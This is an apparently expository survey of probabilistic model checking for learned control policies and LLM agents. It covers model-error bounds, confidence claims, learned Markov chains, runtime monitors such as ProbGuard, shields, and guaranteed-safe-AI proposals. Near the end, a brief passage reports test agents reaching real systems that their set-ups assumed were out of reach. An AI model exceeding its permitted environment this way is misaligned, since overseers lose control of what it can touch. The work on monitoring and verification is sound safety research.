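If a regulator allows a failure probability of 5%, an exact value shows whether the policy passes, and simulation can show this with a small chance of error. Upper bounds and certificates can show that a policy passes but not that it fails. The aircraft bound of 0.0605 is above 5%, so it doesn't show whether that policy passes.

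The stockout figure applies to only one initial stock, while the aircraft bound covers every starting state. The stockout figure would be wrong for a blood bank that opens with half that stock, but Storm can compute the right one from the same chain if the chain includes that state.

### The premises behind every number

A PCTL requirement covers only the event and time horizon it specifies. The blood-bank query gives the probability of an empty store, not of a patient going without platelets. A risk of 2.9% over 100 days becomes about 10% over a year if the daily risk stays the same, and a blood bank that adopts the policy will probably use it for longer than 100 days.

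The policy in use also has to match the policy in the chain. This requires the same weights and the same order, units and scale for the network's inputs, which the surrounding software determines. If the hospital's software counted stock in single platelet pools instead of the model's units of four pools, every stock figure would be four times too large, and the network would order as if the store were nearly full.

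Ties matter for the same reason. If a network gives a0 and a1 the same score in state 0 of the four-state example, the failure probability depends on how the program breaks the tie. It is 0.14 if the program takes the first tied action, 0.68 if it takes the last, and 0.41 if it picks at random. Exact ties are rare, but processors that round differently can rank nearly equal scores in opposite orders.

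Developers can test this premise on every reachable state when the chain is small. The chain lists every state that the policy can reach in the model, so they can feed all 5,209 blood-bank states to the deployed software and compare its orders with those in the chain. If all of them match, the software and the checked policy induce the same Markov chain.

No such list exists for the match between the model and the world. Gross took his demand figures from a single region of the Netherlands, and he warns that a policy verified on them may not transfer to hospitals with different demand. His model also draws demand in multiples of four pools. Wednesday demand in the model averages 32 pools, with a standard deviation of about 11. If hospitals requested pools one at a time and independently, the standard deviation would be below 6, and the model would probably overstate the risk of a stockout.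 If one patient often needs several pools, the model may be more accurate.

A model that overestimates risk at each step can still underestimate it over a whole run if it treats errors at different steps as independent, as the taxiway model does. Katz and colleagues state their aircraft guarantee "with respect to" their model of how aircraft move, which they call conservative. In that model, the probability that a pilot accelerates in the wrong direction for five seconds in a row is about 0.0003, but a pilot who misreads the advice might well do so. They leave other models of pilots' responses to future work.

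According to Marzari and colleagues, interpreting a guarantee requires knowing which aspects of the policy's interaction with its environment the method preserves and which it abstracts away. In the aircraft case, it preserves the chance of a wrong response but not its persistence.

### How far an error in the model can move the result

Sometimes a developer can limit how wrong the model is at each step. Suppose that, for every state and every action the policy takes there, the model's distribution over next states differs from the real one by at most e in total variation distance. The effect on a probability over H steps follows from an argument that pairs each run of the model with a run of the real system:

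1. Start both runs in the same state. The policy receives the same input in both, so it takes the same action.
2. Two distributions at total variation distance e overlap in all but a share e of their probability. The two next states can therefore be drawn together so that they agree with probability at least 1 − e.
3. Repeat this for H steps. The runs are identical all the way through with probability at least (1 − e)^H.
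4. If the runs are identical, either both fail or neither does. The two failure probabilities can therefore differ by at most the chance that the runs separate.

Over H steps, the difference is at most 1 − (1 − e)^H, which is never more than H · e. An e of at most 0.00005 therefore keeps the difference below 0.01 over 200 steps.

In the four-state example, a run makes at most two moves. With e = 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the policy that picks a0 fails with probability at most 0.14 + 0.19 = 0.33. The worst real system of this kind shifts 0.1 of the probability from the goal to failure in both state 0 and state 1, and fails with probability 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.31, so the bound is nearly tight.

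The bound approaches 1 as H grows, which is a problem for certificates without a time limit. But the expected number of steps until a run stops can replace H, because a separation between runs matters only if it happens before they stop. In the four-state example this is 1.7 steps, and 0.14 + 0.1 · 1.7 is exactly 0.31. For a reach-avoid supermartingale that falls by ε per step, the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε, so a certified probability p guarantees at least p − e/ε in the real system. If ε is 0.01 and e is 0.0001, the guaranteed probability is one percentage point below p.

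### The demand that the blood-bank model leaves out

In the platelet model, e is easy to calculate. The model cuts off the Poisson distribution of demand at 20 units and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Gross lists this as a limitation and says it slightly distorts the tail, but doesn't give a figure. The figures below follow from his demand rates.

The total variation distance between the full distribution and the cut one equals the probability that the cut removes.

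| Day | Average demand (units) | Probability of a demand above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 8 | 0.000094 |
| Monday, Friday | 6.5 | 0.000005 each |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 5 | 0.00000008 each |
| Sunday | 3.25 | 0.00000000005 |
| Saturday | 1.75 | practically 0 |

These add up to about 0.0001 a week, nearly all of it from Wednesdays. The order steps are deterministic and add nothing. The 200-step horizon covers a little over 14 weeks, so the cut can change any probability over that horizon by at most about 0.0015.

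The possible error hardly matters for the trained policy, whose stockout probability would still lie between about 0.0275 and 0.0305. But it is almost five million times larger than the minimum over all policies, 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰. The real error is probably far smaller than 0.0015, since a huge demand on a Wednesday does not empty the store if an order arrives the next morning. Even so, the chance of a demand above 20 on any of the 14 Sundays is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than twice the minimum. The minimum is therefore accurate for the cut model but is not evidence about probabilities that small in the uncut model.

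This error is avoidable because the store never holds more than 30 units, so any demand of 30 or more empties the shelves. A model with the outcomes 0 to 29 and "30 or more" would have no truncation error in its stock levels, but would need up to 31 outcomes per demand step instead of 21.

Errors in the demand rates are much harder to handle this way. If real demand were 5% higher than the model's on every day of the week, the total variation distance would be between 0.03 and 0.06 each day. Over 100 days, the bound on the difference in stockout probability would be 0.99, which is too large to be useful. The real difference is surely smaller, but the bound has to hold for every distribution error of that size, including the most harmful one.

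When an error has a known form, it is better to change the model and recalculate. Gross proposes repeating the check with different demand rates, to cover seasonal changes or a pandemic without retraining the policy. None of his four reported analyses does this, so it is still unknown how quickly the 2.9% grows with demand.

Systems with continuous noise are sensitive to small modeling errors too. If the noise is Gaussian and a motor pushes a robot a tenth of a standard deviation further than the model assumes, the total variation distance is about 0.04 at every step. After 60 steps the bound exceeds 0.9.

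### Doubt about the model limits the claim

Often nobody can put a limit on e, and an engineer can offer at most a degree of confidence that the model is good enough for its result to hold. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out what can be concluded from such a statement. The paper is about safety software in general, but its argument applies unchanged to a policy with a computed failure probability.

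Suppose an expert believes with probability 1 − x that a system's failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance that the system fails the next time someone uses it is then at most

(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

The failure probability that engineers can claim is never smaller than their doubt about the model. If a model checker returns a failure probability of one in a million and the engineers have 1% doubt about the model, they can claim only 0.010001, or about 1%. Better algorithms, a finer grid or a longer proof could lower that figure by only about one in a million. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a claim of one in 1,000 requires 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 10,000.

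The computed probability of 2.9% is below the blood bank's 5% limit. Allowing for 1% doubt raises the claim to 3.9%, which still passes, but any doubt above about 2.2% takes it over the limit.

A wrong model does not make failure certain, so an expert who can defend a limit on the failure probability in that case may use it. If the policy would fail at most 10% of the time even when the model is wrong, the failure probability that can be claimed for the one-in-a-million result falls from 1% to about 0.1%. That is still a thousand times the computed value, and the 10% limit needs its own evidence, which cannot come from the model.

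The doubt x is a judgement, separate from the confidence level of a simulation. A statistical check with 99.9999% confidence accounts for the chance that the sampled runs are unrepresentative, but not for an error that every run shares, such as the wrong friction in the simulator.

Doubt about the model also does not add up over repeated use, because a model that is wrong today will be wrong tomorrow too. A 1% chance that the model is wrong would become a 63% chance of failure over 100 uses only if the errors were independent. In the worst case, the system has a 1% chance of failing at the first use and otherwise works almost every time. But a company that installs the same policy in 100 warehouses gets little protection from the number of copies, because they may all fail together if the model is wrong.

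### What successful use adds

Experience with the real system reduces the penalty quickly. After even one use without a failure, the worst case can no longer be a system that always fails. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst case then puts the doubtful probability x on a single failure probability z, high enough to be harmful but low enough to be compatible with the clean record. Their table for an expert with 99% confidence in a failure probability of at most 0.0005 includes these values:

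| Uses without a failure | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 |

The claim approaches 0.0005 but never falls below it, however long the clean record, because the expert said nothing about lower values.

For the one-in-a-million result with 1% doubt, the same formula gives a claimed failure probability of roughly 0.000001 + 0.0037/n after n failure-free uses. The claim falls to two in a million after about 3,700 such uses, whereas a developer with no prior confidence needs about 3 million to show one in a million at 95% confidence. The two claims are not quite the same kind, but the difference in the number of uses shows how much a model check can contribute when people have good reason to trust the model.

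The 3,700 failure-free uses have to be of the real system, in conditions typical of its operation, with a reliable way to notice failures. Simulated runs don't count, because they come from the model whose accuracy is in question. For a robot that finishes a task in one minute, 3,700 uses take less than three days. For a blood bank whose requirement covers 100 days, they take about 1,000 years.

Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was required to have a failure probability of at most one in 10,000 per demand, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker requirement, and later tests of the software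 in realistic conditions supported it with high confidence. Developers of a learned policy can likewise add an independent safeguard so that the policy itself has a weaker requirement to meet.

### Checking one policy against a range of dynamics

A developer who doubts particular probabilities in the environment model can replace each one with an interval and compute the worst case for the fixed policy. Suppose the chance of failing from state 1 in the four-state example could be anything from 0.2 to 0.3. Under a0, the failure probability is then between 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21. If the limit is 0.25, the policy passes for every value in the interval. Robust value iteration performs this calculation for larger models.

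The intervals can come from records of real operation. If 200 out of 1,000 recorded visits to state 1 ended in failure, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that a visit ends in failure is about 0.18 to 0.23. If the probabilities in state 0 are known exactly, the policy's failure probability then lies between 0.12 and 0.16 with the same confidence.

An interval for one environment is not enough if the environment itself changes from one use to the next. A drone meets different wind every day. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, treat each day as a separate MDP drawn from an unknown distribution, with the wind as the parameter that determines its transition probabilities. Nobody knows the distribution or any of the individual MDPs, but the drone can record runs in each. The method works as follows:

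1. Divide the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set.
2. Produce a policy from the training set by any method, including ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. In each verification environment, count how often each action in each state led to each next state. Turn the counts into an interval MDP that contains the true one with a chosen confidence.
4. Calculate the fixed policy's worst-case performance in each interval MDP.
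5. Combine these values into a single guarantee, which states a performance level and limits the risk that the policy falls below it in a new environment.

The last step is simplest if the performance in each environment is known exactly. The rule for runs without a failure then applies. With 300 verification environments, the chance that a new environment is worse than the worst of the 300 is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. Schnitzer and colleagues extend this reasoning, known as scenario optimisation, to the case where each performance value is only a lower bound that might be wrong.

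Users can also discard the k worst environments, which raises both the guaranteed performance and the risk that a new environment does worse than the guarantee. Suppose the chance of failing from state 1 is 0.2 on nine days out of ten and 0.3 on the tenth. The policy that picks a0 then has a failure probability of at most 0.21 on every day, at most 0.14 with a 10% risk of a worse day, and 0.147 on average. A hospital given one of these figures would want to know which it was.

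The guarantee does not depend on how the policy was produced, so it suits policies from deep reinforcement learning, whose training algorithms offer no such guarantee in unseen environments. An earlier method, *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023), computes a policy that is robust to every member of a finite sample of parameter values and examines how it will perform on values outside the sample. Finding such a policy is much harder than checking one. Schnitzer and colleagues note that finding the memoryless policy with the best worst case is NP-hard even with two fully known environments, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Checking a given policy in those environments takes two ordinary calculations.

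The guarantee still assumes that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If a drone collected all its data in summer, its guarantee covers only summer days.

### Testing the model against field data

Records from the deployed system can also show that the model is wrong. The easiest quantities to test are the ones that vary every day. In the blood-bank model, weekly demand averages 36 units with a standard deviation of 6. If true average demand were 5% higher, it would take about 44 weeks of records for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A difference half as large would take four times as long.

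Stockouts are too rare to be a good test. At the computed rate, the blood bank would run out about once in nine years, so several years without a stockout would be compatible with a risk well above or below 2.9%. The chain also predicts how often many more common events should happen, such as the stock falling below five units or the policy ordering 14 units. A mismatch in any of these frequencies would be an early warning that the model or the software differs from what the developers checked.

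Field data cannot validate the tail of the distribution. Under the model's demand rate, Wednesday demand exceeds 20 units about once in 200 years. A blood bank cannot tell from its records whether the true frequency is once in 200 years or once in 50. A major accident near a hospital could cause such a demand, and a Poisson distribution fitted to ordinary weeks does not account for accidents. Smaller computed probabilities depend more on such events and are harder to test.

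### Recovering a certificate after a local change

When field data do show a change, the original guarantee no longer applies, and repeating the whole proof can take a lot of computation. Lutz and colleagues developed VeRecycle for changes that affect only a known part of the state space, such as a spill on a warehouse floor. It needs no information about how the system now behaves there, so its result has to hold even if a robot that enters the area gets stuck forever.

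The method uses the values of the existing certificate C, a reach-avoid supermartingale. If the lowest value of C in the changed area is m, the supermartingale inequality limits the probability that the robot enters the area to 1/m. Counting every entry as a failure gives the new guarantee:

new threshold = the smaller of the old threshold and 1 − 1/m.

If m is below 1, the certificate supports no threshold. Lutz and colleagues prove that this is the highest threshold the old certificate can support when nothing is known about the new dynamics.

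The certificate for the four-state example has the value 1.414 in state 1 and proves a success probability of 0.857. If the behaviour in state 1 changes in an unknown way, the formula gives a new bound of 1 − 1/1.414 = 0.29. This bound is almost exact, because in the worst case every run through state 1 fails and only the 30% that go straight to the goal succeed. If the change affects state 0, where every run starts and C is 1, the formula gives 0.

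In the paper's main example, a robot's move between two neighbouring rooms of a nine-room warehouse is certified to succeed with probability at least 0.88. A spill then makes a third room unsafe, and VeRecycle lowers this threshold to 0.70 without any new training. The robot's full journey crosses several rooms, with one policy and one certificate for each move. When the spill affects a room on the original route, the guarantee for that route drops to zero. VeRecycle recalculates the threshold for every move and finds the route whose thresholds have the highest product. This route avoids the spill and succeeds with probability at least 0.33.

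Lutz and colleagues tested 63 combinations of a task and a changed room, using policies trained with PPO. Certifying again from scratch took about 15 minutes on average, roughly a thousand times as long as VeRecycle, and gave lower thresholds. For full journeys, the average threshold was 0.38 with VeRecycle and 0.20 from scratch. Using the old certificate as the starting point for a new search gave 0.42, but took much more computation than VeRecycle.

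The quality of the old certificate limits the result. A search stops at the first certificate that meets the conditions, so the certificate's values may be low in rooms that the robot almost never visits. Those rooms then look likely to be visited, which makes the recovered threshold too low. Seven of the nine tasks had certificates with this defect. When the changed room was next to the final destination, the threshold for the journey averaged 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the search that started from the old certificate.

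VeRecycle also assumes that nothing has changed in the rest of the warehouse. This can hold after a spill or when there is a new obstacle. But worn wheels change how the robot moves in every room, including the one where it starts, so VeRecycle can't preserve any threshold above 0, and the developer has to certify the policy again with a new model.

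## Whether the approach can reach advanced AI agents

The blood-bank policy reads eight numbers and chooses from 31 order sizes, whereas an AI agent built on a large language model reads and writes text. The agent can run commands, search the web, send messages and operate other software, and it keeps a record of what it has done. According to *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), such agents take tens to hundreds of steps per task.

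A PRISM model lists its actions in advance, but an agent that writes commands has no such list. If there are 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time) to choose from, a 20-token command can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. The agent writes only one command in each state, so the number of possible commands is not itself a problem, but the environment model must supply the outcome of whichever command the agent writes.

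The state is also much larger, because it has to include everything that affects what happens next. For an agent, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists the state of the task, the agent's memory and the history of its tool calls. The state also includes any files the agent can edit and, if it writes to people, what they know and intend. Nobody has a probability distribution over how a particular customer will answer an email.

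### How many calls an exact check needs

The exact method queries the policy once for every reachable state. A small network takes milliseconds per query, but a large language model may take a second or more. At one second per call, a million reachable states take 11.6 days in sequence. Making a thousand calls at a time would reduce this to about 17 minutes at best, because the program can only query states it has already found and may not always have a thousand ready. At one cent per call, the total is $10,000 either way, so a check of this size is expensive but possible.

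That calculation applies to a policy whose actions depend only on the current state. If the agent remembers what it has seen, the program has to query it once for every history. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories after 20 steps, and querying them all at one second each would take about 3 trillion years. In a more predictable environment, where each command can only succeed or fail, 20 steps produce about a million histories, which would take 12 days to query, but 40 steps produce about a trillion, which would take 35,000 years.

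Simulation avoids this growth because each run follows only one history. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs. With 20 steps per run, that is about 369,000 calls, which take 4.3 days in sequence. Showing that failures happen at most once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or nearly two years of calls. Simulation is therefore the most practical method for an agent with a long memory, but it needs a simulator that behaves like the environment where the agent will work. Marzari and colleagues call formal verification of temporal requirements intractable when the state has many variables or the horizon is long.

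### Language models as policies in small MDPs

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to policies that consist of a language model and a prompt. For each reachable state, the program prompts the language model with the state and a description of the task and the possible actions, then reads an action from the answer. If it finds no valid action, it uses a default action. The rest of the method is unchanged.

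Gross and his co-authors checked five small models of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion weights on three environments from the 2022 study. The table gives each failure probability, with the number of states in the chain in brackets.

| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into a hole | Stock market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result within 5 hours |
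| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Trained network | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Some of the zero failure probabilities are misleading. Mistral's chain for Frozen Lake has four states and ten transitions, which fits a policy that always answers "up". Such an agent would slide back and forth along the top edge, never falling into a hole and never reaching the frisbee. The taxi prompt gave the language model its position and fuel level and told it to reach the gas station, but did not mention passengers. The two models that never ran out of fuel visited 6 and 11 states, compared with 252 for the trained network, so they probably delivered no passengers. An "until" query that also required reaching the goal would detect such policies.

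Each result describes the language model together with its prompt, the rule for reading its answers and a fixed random seed, which makes the model always give the same answer to the same prompt. Changing one sentence of the prompt creates a new policy, so the program has to build a new chain.

Deployed agents often sample their answers instead. If the answer is a single word, a program could read the action probabilities from the model's distribution over next tokens, but Ollama, which ran the models, gave no access to it. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it, and a program can only estimate it. Estimating it to within 0.01 would take 18,445 answers per state. By the model-error bound, errors of that size in every state could still change a probability over 200 steps by up to 0.87.

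Querying the language models took most of the time. Llama took 678 seconds for 691 states, about one second each. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. At that speed, a million states would take 28 years. Faster hardware would shorten this considerably, but the most capable agents also reason at length before they act, so the time per state remains a problem. The failure probabilities are also weak evidence about today's much larger models.

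*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies the same logic to the text that a language model generates, without an environment. The check must be bounded because the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. Keeping only the five most likely tokens at each of ten positions still leaves 9.8 million texts. Such a check can show how likely a model is to write a given phrase, but not what happens after an agent sends it.

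### Learning a chain from recorded runs

Most agents work in environments that nobody has modeled as an MDP. Several teams therefore record an agent's runs, learn a Markov chain from the recordings and model check that chain. This is feasible because agents repeat the same kinds of steps. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports only 6 to 42 kinds of activity in the recordings it covers.

TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), works as follows:

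1. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, any error code and whether the agent was retrying.
2. It groups similar steps into clusters, which become the states of the chain, and adds one end state for success and one for failure.
3. It counts how often each state follows each other state, and adds 1 to every count so that a move missing from the recordings still gets a small probability.
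4. It tests whether a chain that also remembers the previous state would fit better, and whether the chain predicts the time to success correctly.

The added counts matter when there are few runs. Suppose 100 recorded runs of the four-state example under a0 match the true probabilities exactly, so 14 fail. Counting failures gives 0.14, but the learned chain gives 0.153 because the added counts allow a few impossible moves, such as going straight from state 0 to failure.

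Unlike a count of failures, the chain could let a company estimate how often its refund agent would succeed with a larger step limit or a fallback search tool, without running the benchmark again. In seven controlled tests, the chain's predicted success rate at any step limit was within 0.053 of the rate in runs that the program had not used for learning. The method has not yet been tested on recordings from SWE-bench and τ-bench, two widely used agent benchmarks, so it is unclear how well it works on realistic tasks.

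*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned Markov chain to warn of danger while an agent is working. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard learns the transition probabilities from recorded runs, and PRISM calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the robot or adds a warning to its prompt. The table shows the results for simulated household tasks with a threshold of 0.9 and an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

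| Response to danger | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent prevents most unsafe runs, but 87% of runs then end with neither an unsafe event nor a completed task. In a separate driving-simulator test, the program raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but it flagged 75% of the safe scenarios at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7. The learned probabilities are therefore more useful for ranking situations by danger than for estimating the actual risk.

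Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that a formal guarantee, with an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence, would take between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task and the strength of the guarantee. Hoeffding's bound also requires 185 runs to estimate a single failure probability by counting failures, so learning a chain doesn't save any runs. The chain's advantage is that it also gives an estimate for every state in the middle of a run.

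### What a learned chain leaves out

The guarantee that Wang and colleagues describe covers errors from too few runs, but not from a poor choice of states. Suppose the recordings of the four-state example label both state 0 and state 1 as "working". In 100 typical runs under a0, "working" leads to "working" 70 times, to the goal 86 times and to failure 14 times. The chain built from these counts still has the correct overall failure probability, 0.14. But a monitor using it would also report 0.14 for a run that has already reached state 1, where the true risk is 0.2. The chain also gives failure in the first step a probability of 0.08, although this can't happen.

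*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by inferring the states from what happens later. A language model sorts each action and its result into a category. An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways. With enough runs, states 0 and 1 would stay separate, because only state 1 leads directly to failure. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used 20 runs per task, which provide little evidence for telling states apart. Even if none of the 20 runs fails, the failure probability could be as high as 14%.

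Categories also hide the content of an action. Two emails may both count as "message sent" even though only one contains a customer's bank details. If the safety requirement concerns bank details, the chain can't be used to check it unless someone adds that distinction before the chain is learned.

A learned chain also combines the agent and its surroundings in one set of probabilities, so a developer who changes the language model, the tools or the kind of customer has to record new runs. Adding a monitor that warns the agent also requires new runs, because the chain describes how the agent behaves without warnings. Gross and colleagues could put the same taxi policy in a car with a smaller tank because their MDP described the car separately from the policy.

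*Automata from Agent Traces* offers some evidence that an agent's tools and tasks, rather than its language model, determine most of the structure of its behavior. On τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a single finite-state machine could reproduce the recorded sequences of steps from four different language models. However, a machine that allowed every sequence would also reproduce them all. Agents that take the same kinds of steps can also fail at very different rates.

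### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to make this kind of check the basis for trusting advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that a safe AI system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

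Probabilistic model checking already has this structure on a small scale, with an MDP as the world model, a PCTL requirement as the specification and Storm as the verifier. The proposal is to extend it to far more complex systems. It is based on the argument that tests alone are not enough for highly capable AI, because passing them does not show how a system will behave in situations they leave out.

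Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded British body. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part of the programme would develop a language for writing world models and checking proofs. Another, budgeted at £18 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, would use frontier AI to help experts model complex real-world systems. A third would apply the results in practice.

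ARIA has since moved the programme's effort away from the machine-learning part as originally planned, expanded the work on tools and turned the applications towards cybersecurity. It attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. The programme still aims to build a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI. But the machine-learning part was meant to help people build models of complicated systems, and such models are the main thing missing for checking an advanced agent.

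Dalrymple has become less optimistic about the timing. In January 2026, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he said that the science needed to make advanced systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He called controlling and mitigating the downsides the "next best thing".

Delgrange points out that methods requiring an explicit, finite model and an exhaustive search are impractical in open-ended environments. In his 2026 proposal, agents build the missing models as they work. A language model observes an unfamiliar situation and writes a PRISM program describing it. A model checker tests the program against the requirement and reports any violations or inconsistencies. The language model then revises the program or divides the task into smaller ones, the agent acts, and the new observations start the next round. For example, if a warehouse robot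 found a corridor blocked, the language model would update the program and the robot would plan a new route.

This could make models much easier to write. However, the model checker compares the program with the requirement, not with the warehouse, so a program that leaves out the forklifts can still pass every check. Only observing the warehouse can reveal the omission, which might go unnoticed until there is a collision.

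### Objections about people and the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are unrealistic. A proof concerns symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. He thinks the threats that worry people most involve systems too complex to model in enough detail, such as living cells and human societies, and that even a good model needs accurate data about starting conditions. He expects at most guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

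The objection is strongest for agents that deal with people. A model of an email agent would need the probability of each possible reply to each possible message. Developers can estimate average probabilities from past replies, but people may react differently if they know they are writing to a machine, and someone who wants to cheat the agent will look for messages to which the model assigns a low probability. Because people's behaviour depends on the agent's policy, changing the agent also changes its environment.

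A requirement can be as hard to write as the model. "Runs out of stock" is a condition on one variable, but "misleads the customer" is not a condition on any variable a program can read. Someone has to supply a detector for it, which will make mistakes.

More computing power doesn't remove these difficulties. If engineers think there is a 20% chance that their model of human replies is badly wrong, and cannot limit the damage in that case, they can't claim a failure probability below 20%, however good the verifier is.

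### Narrow tasks, cautious models and simple guards

One reply is to check agents only in tasks that people can model. A refund process, for example, has a limited number of stages, and company records show how often each one leads to the next. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a Safeguarded AI project, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, that uses probabilistic process models and PRISM to assess AI for business processes. Another Oxford project in the programme studies reinforcement-learning agents that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. The physics of a grid is much better understood than human conversation, though the number of devices makes the state space enormous.

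Another reply is to replace unknown probabilities with cautious limits. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that must follow security rules when the detectors behind those rules can fail. Suppose an agent's message passes through two filters, each of which misses private data 1% of the time. Both would miss it in 0.01% of cases if their mistakes were independent, but in 1% of cases if they miss the same messages. The paper's method calculates an upper limit that holds however the filters' mistakes are related, so it doesn't rely on the independence assumption that weakens the taxiway model. The limit is looser as a result. If a run contains 100 messages with private data, the limit on the probability of at least one leak is 100%, which gives no information.

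*Toward Safe LLM Agents* mentions systems that leave the language model's choices open, so that the check covers anything it might do. The resulting model is an MDP, and its highest failure probability is an upper limit on that of any agent, including one that remembers its whole history. The calculation makes no language model calls, so it avoids their cost. Storm solved the blood bank's full MDP, with 1.7 million states, in this way. But the limit can be uninformative: if an agent can delete files, the limit is 1 because the worst policy deletes all of them.

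A guard that blocks certain actions, often called a shield, makes this limit useful. If a simple program blocks a1 in state 0 of the four-state example, every agent fails with probability 0.14, and nobody has to analyse the agent. A shield can be a table or a small network that a model checker handles easily. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete environments. For a larger agent, a shield could still enforce requirements that depend on a few variables, such as a spending limit or a rule that a person must approve each payment.

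The guarantee holds only if the guard monitors every action and the model includes every way the agent can act. In 2026, OpenAI (in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*) and Anthropic (in a separate disclosure) reported that agents under test had reached real systems that the test set-up assumed were out of reach. A model check of either set-up would have relied on the same false assumption.

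Developers can also leave the agent out of the final system and deploy only something it has produced. In Gross's weight-space study, a language model wrote a small policy network, and Storm checked that network before it controlled anything. The language model could be arbitrarily large and unpredictable because it made no decisions after the check. This approach suits tasks such as ordering platelets or steering a taxi, where a few hundred neurons can represent a good policy. It does not help with tasks that need the language model itself, such as answering a customer's letter.
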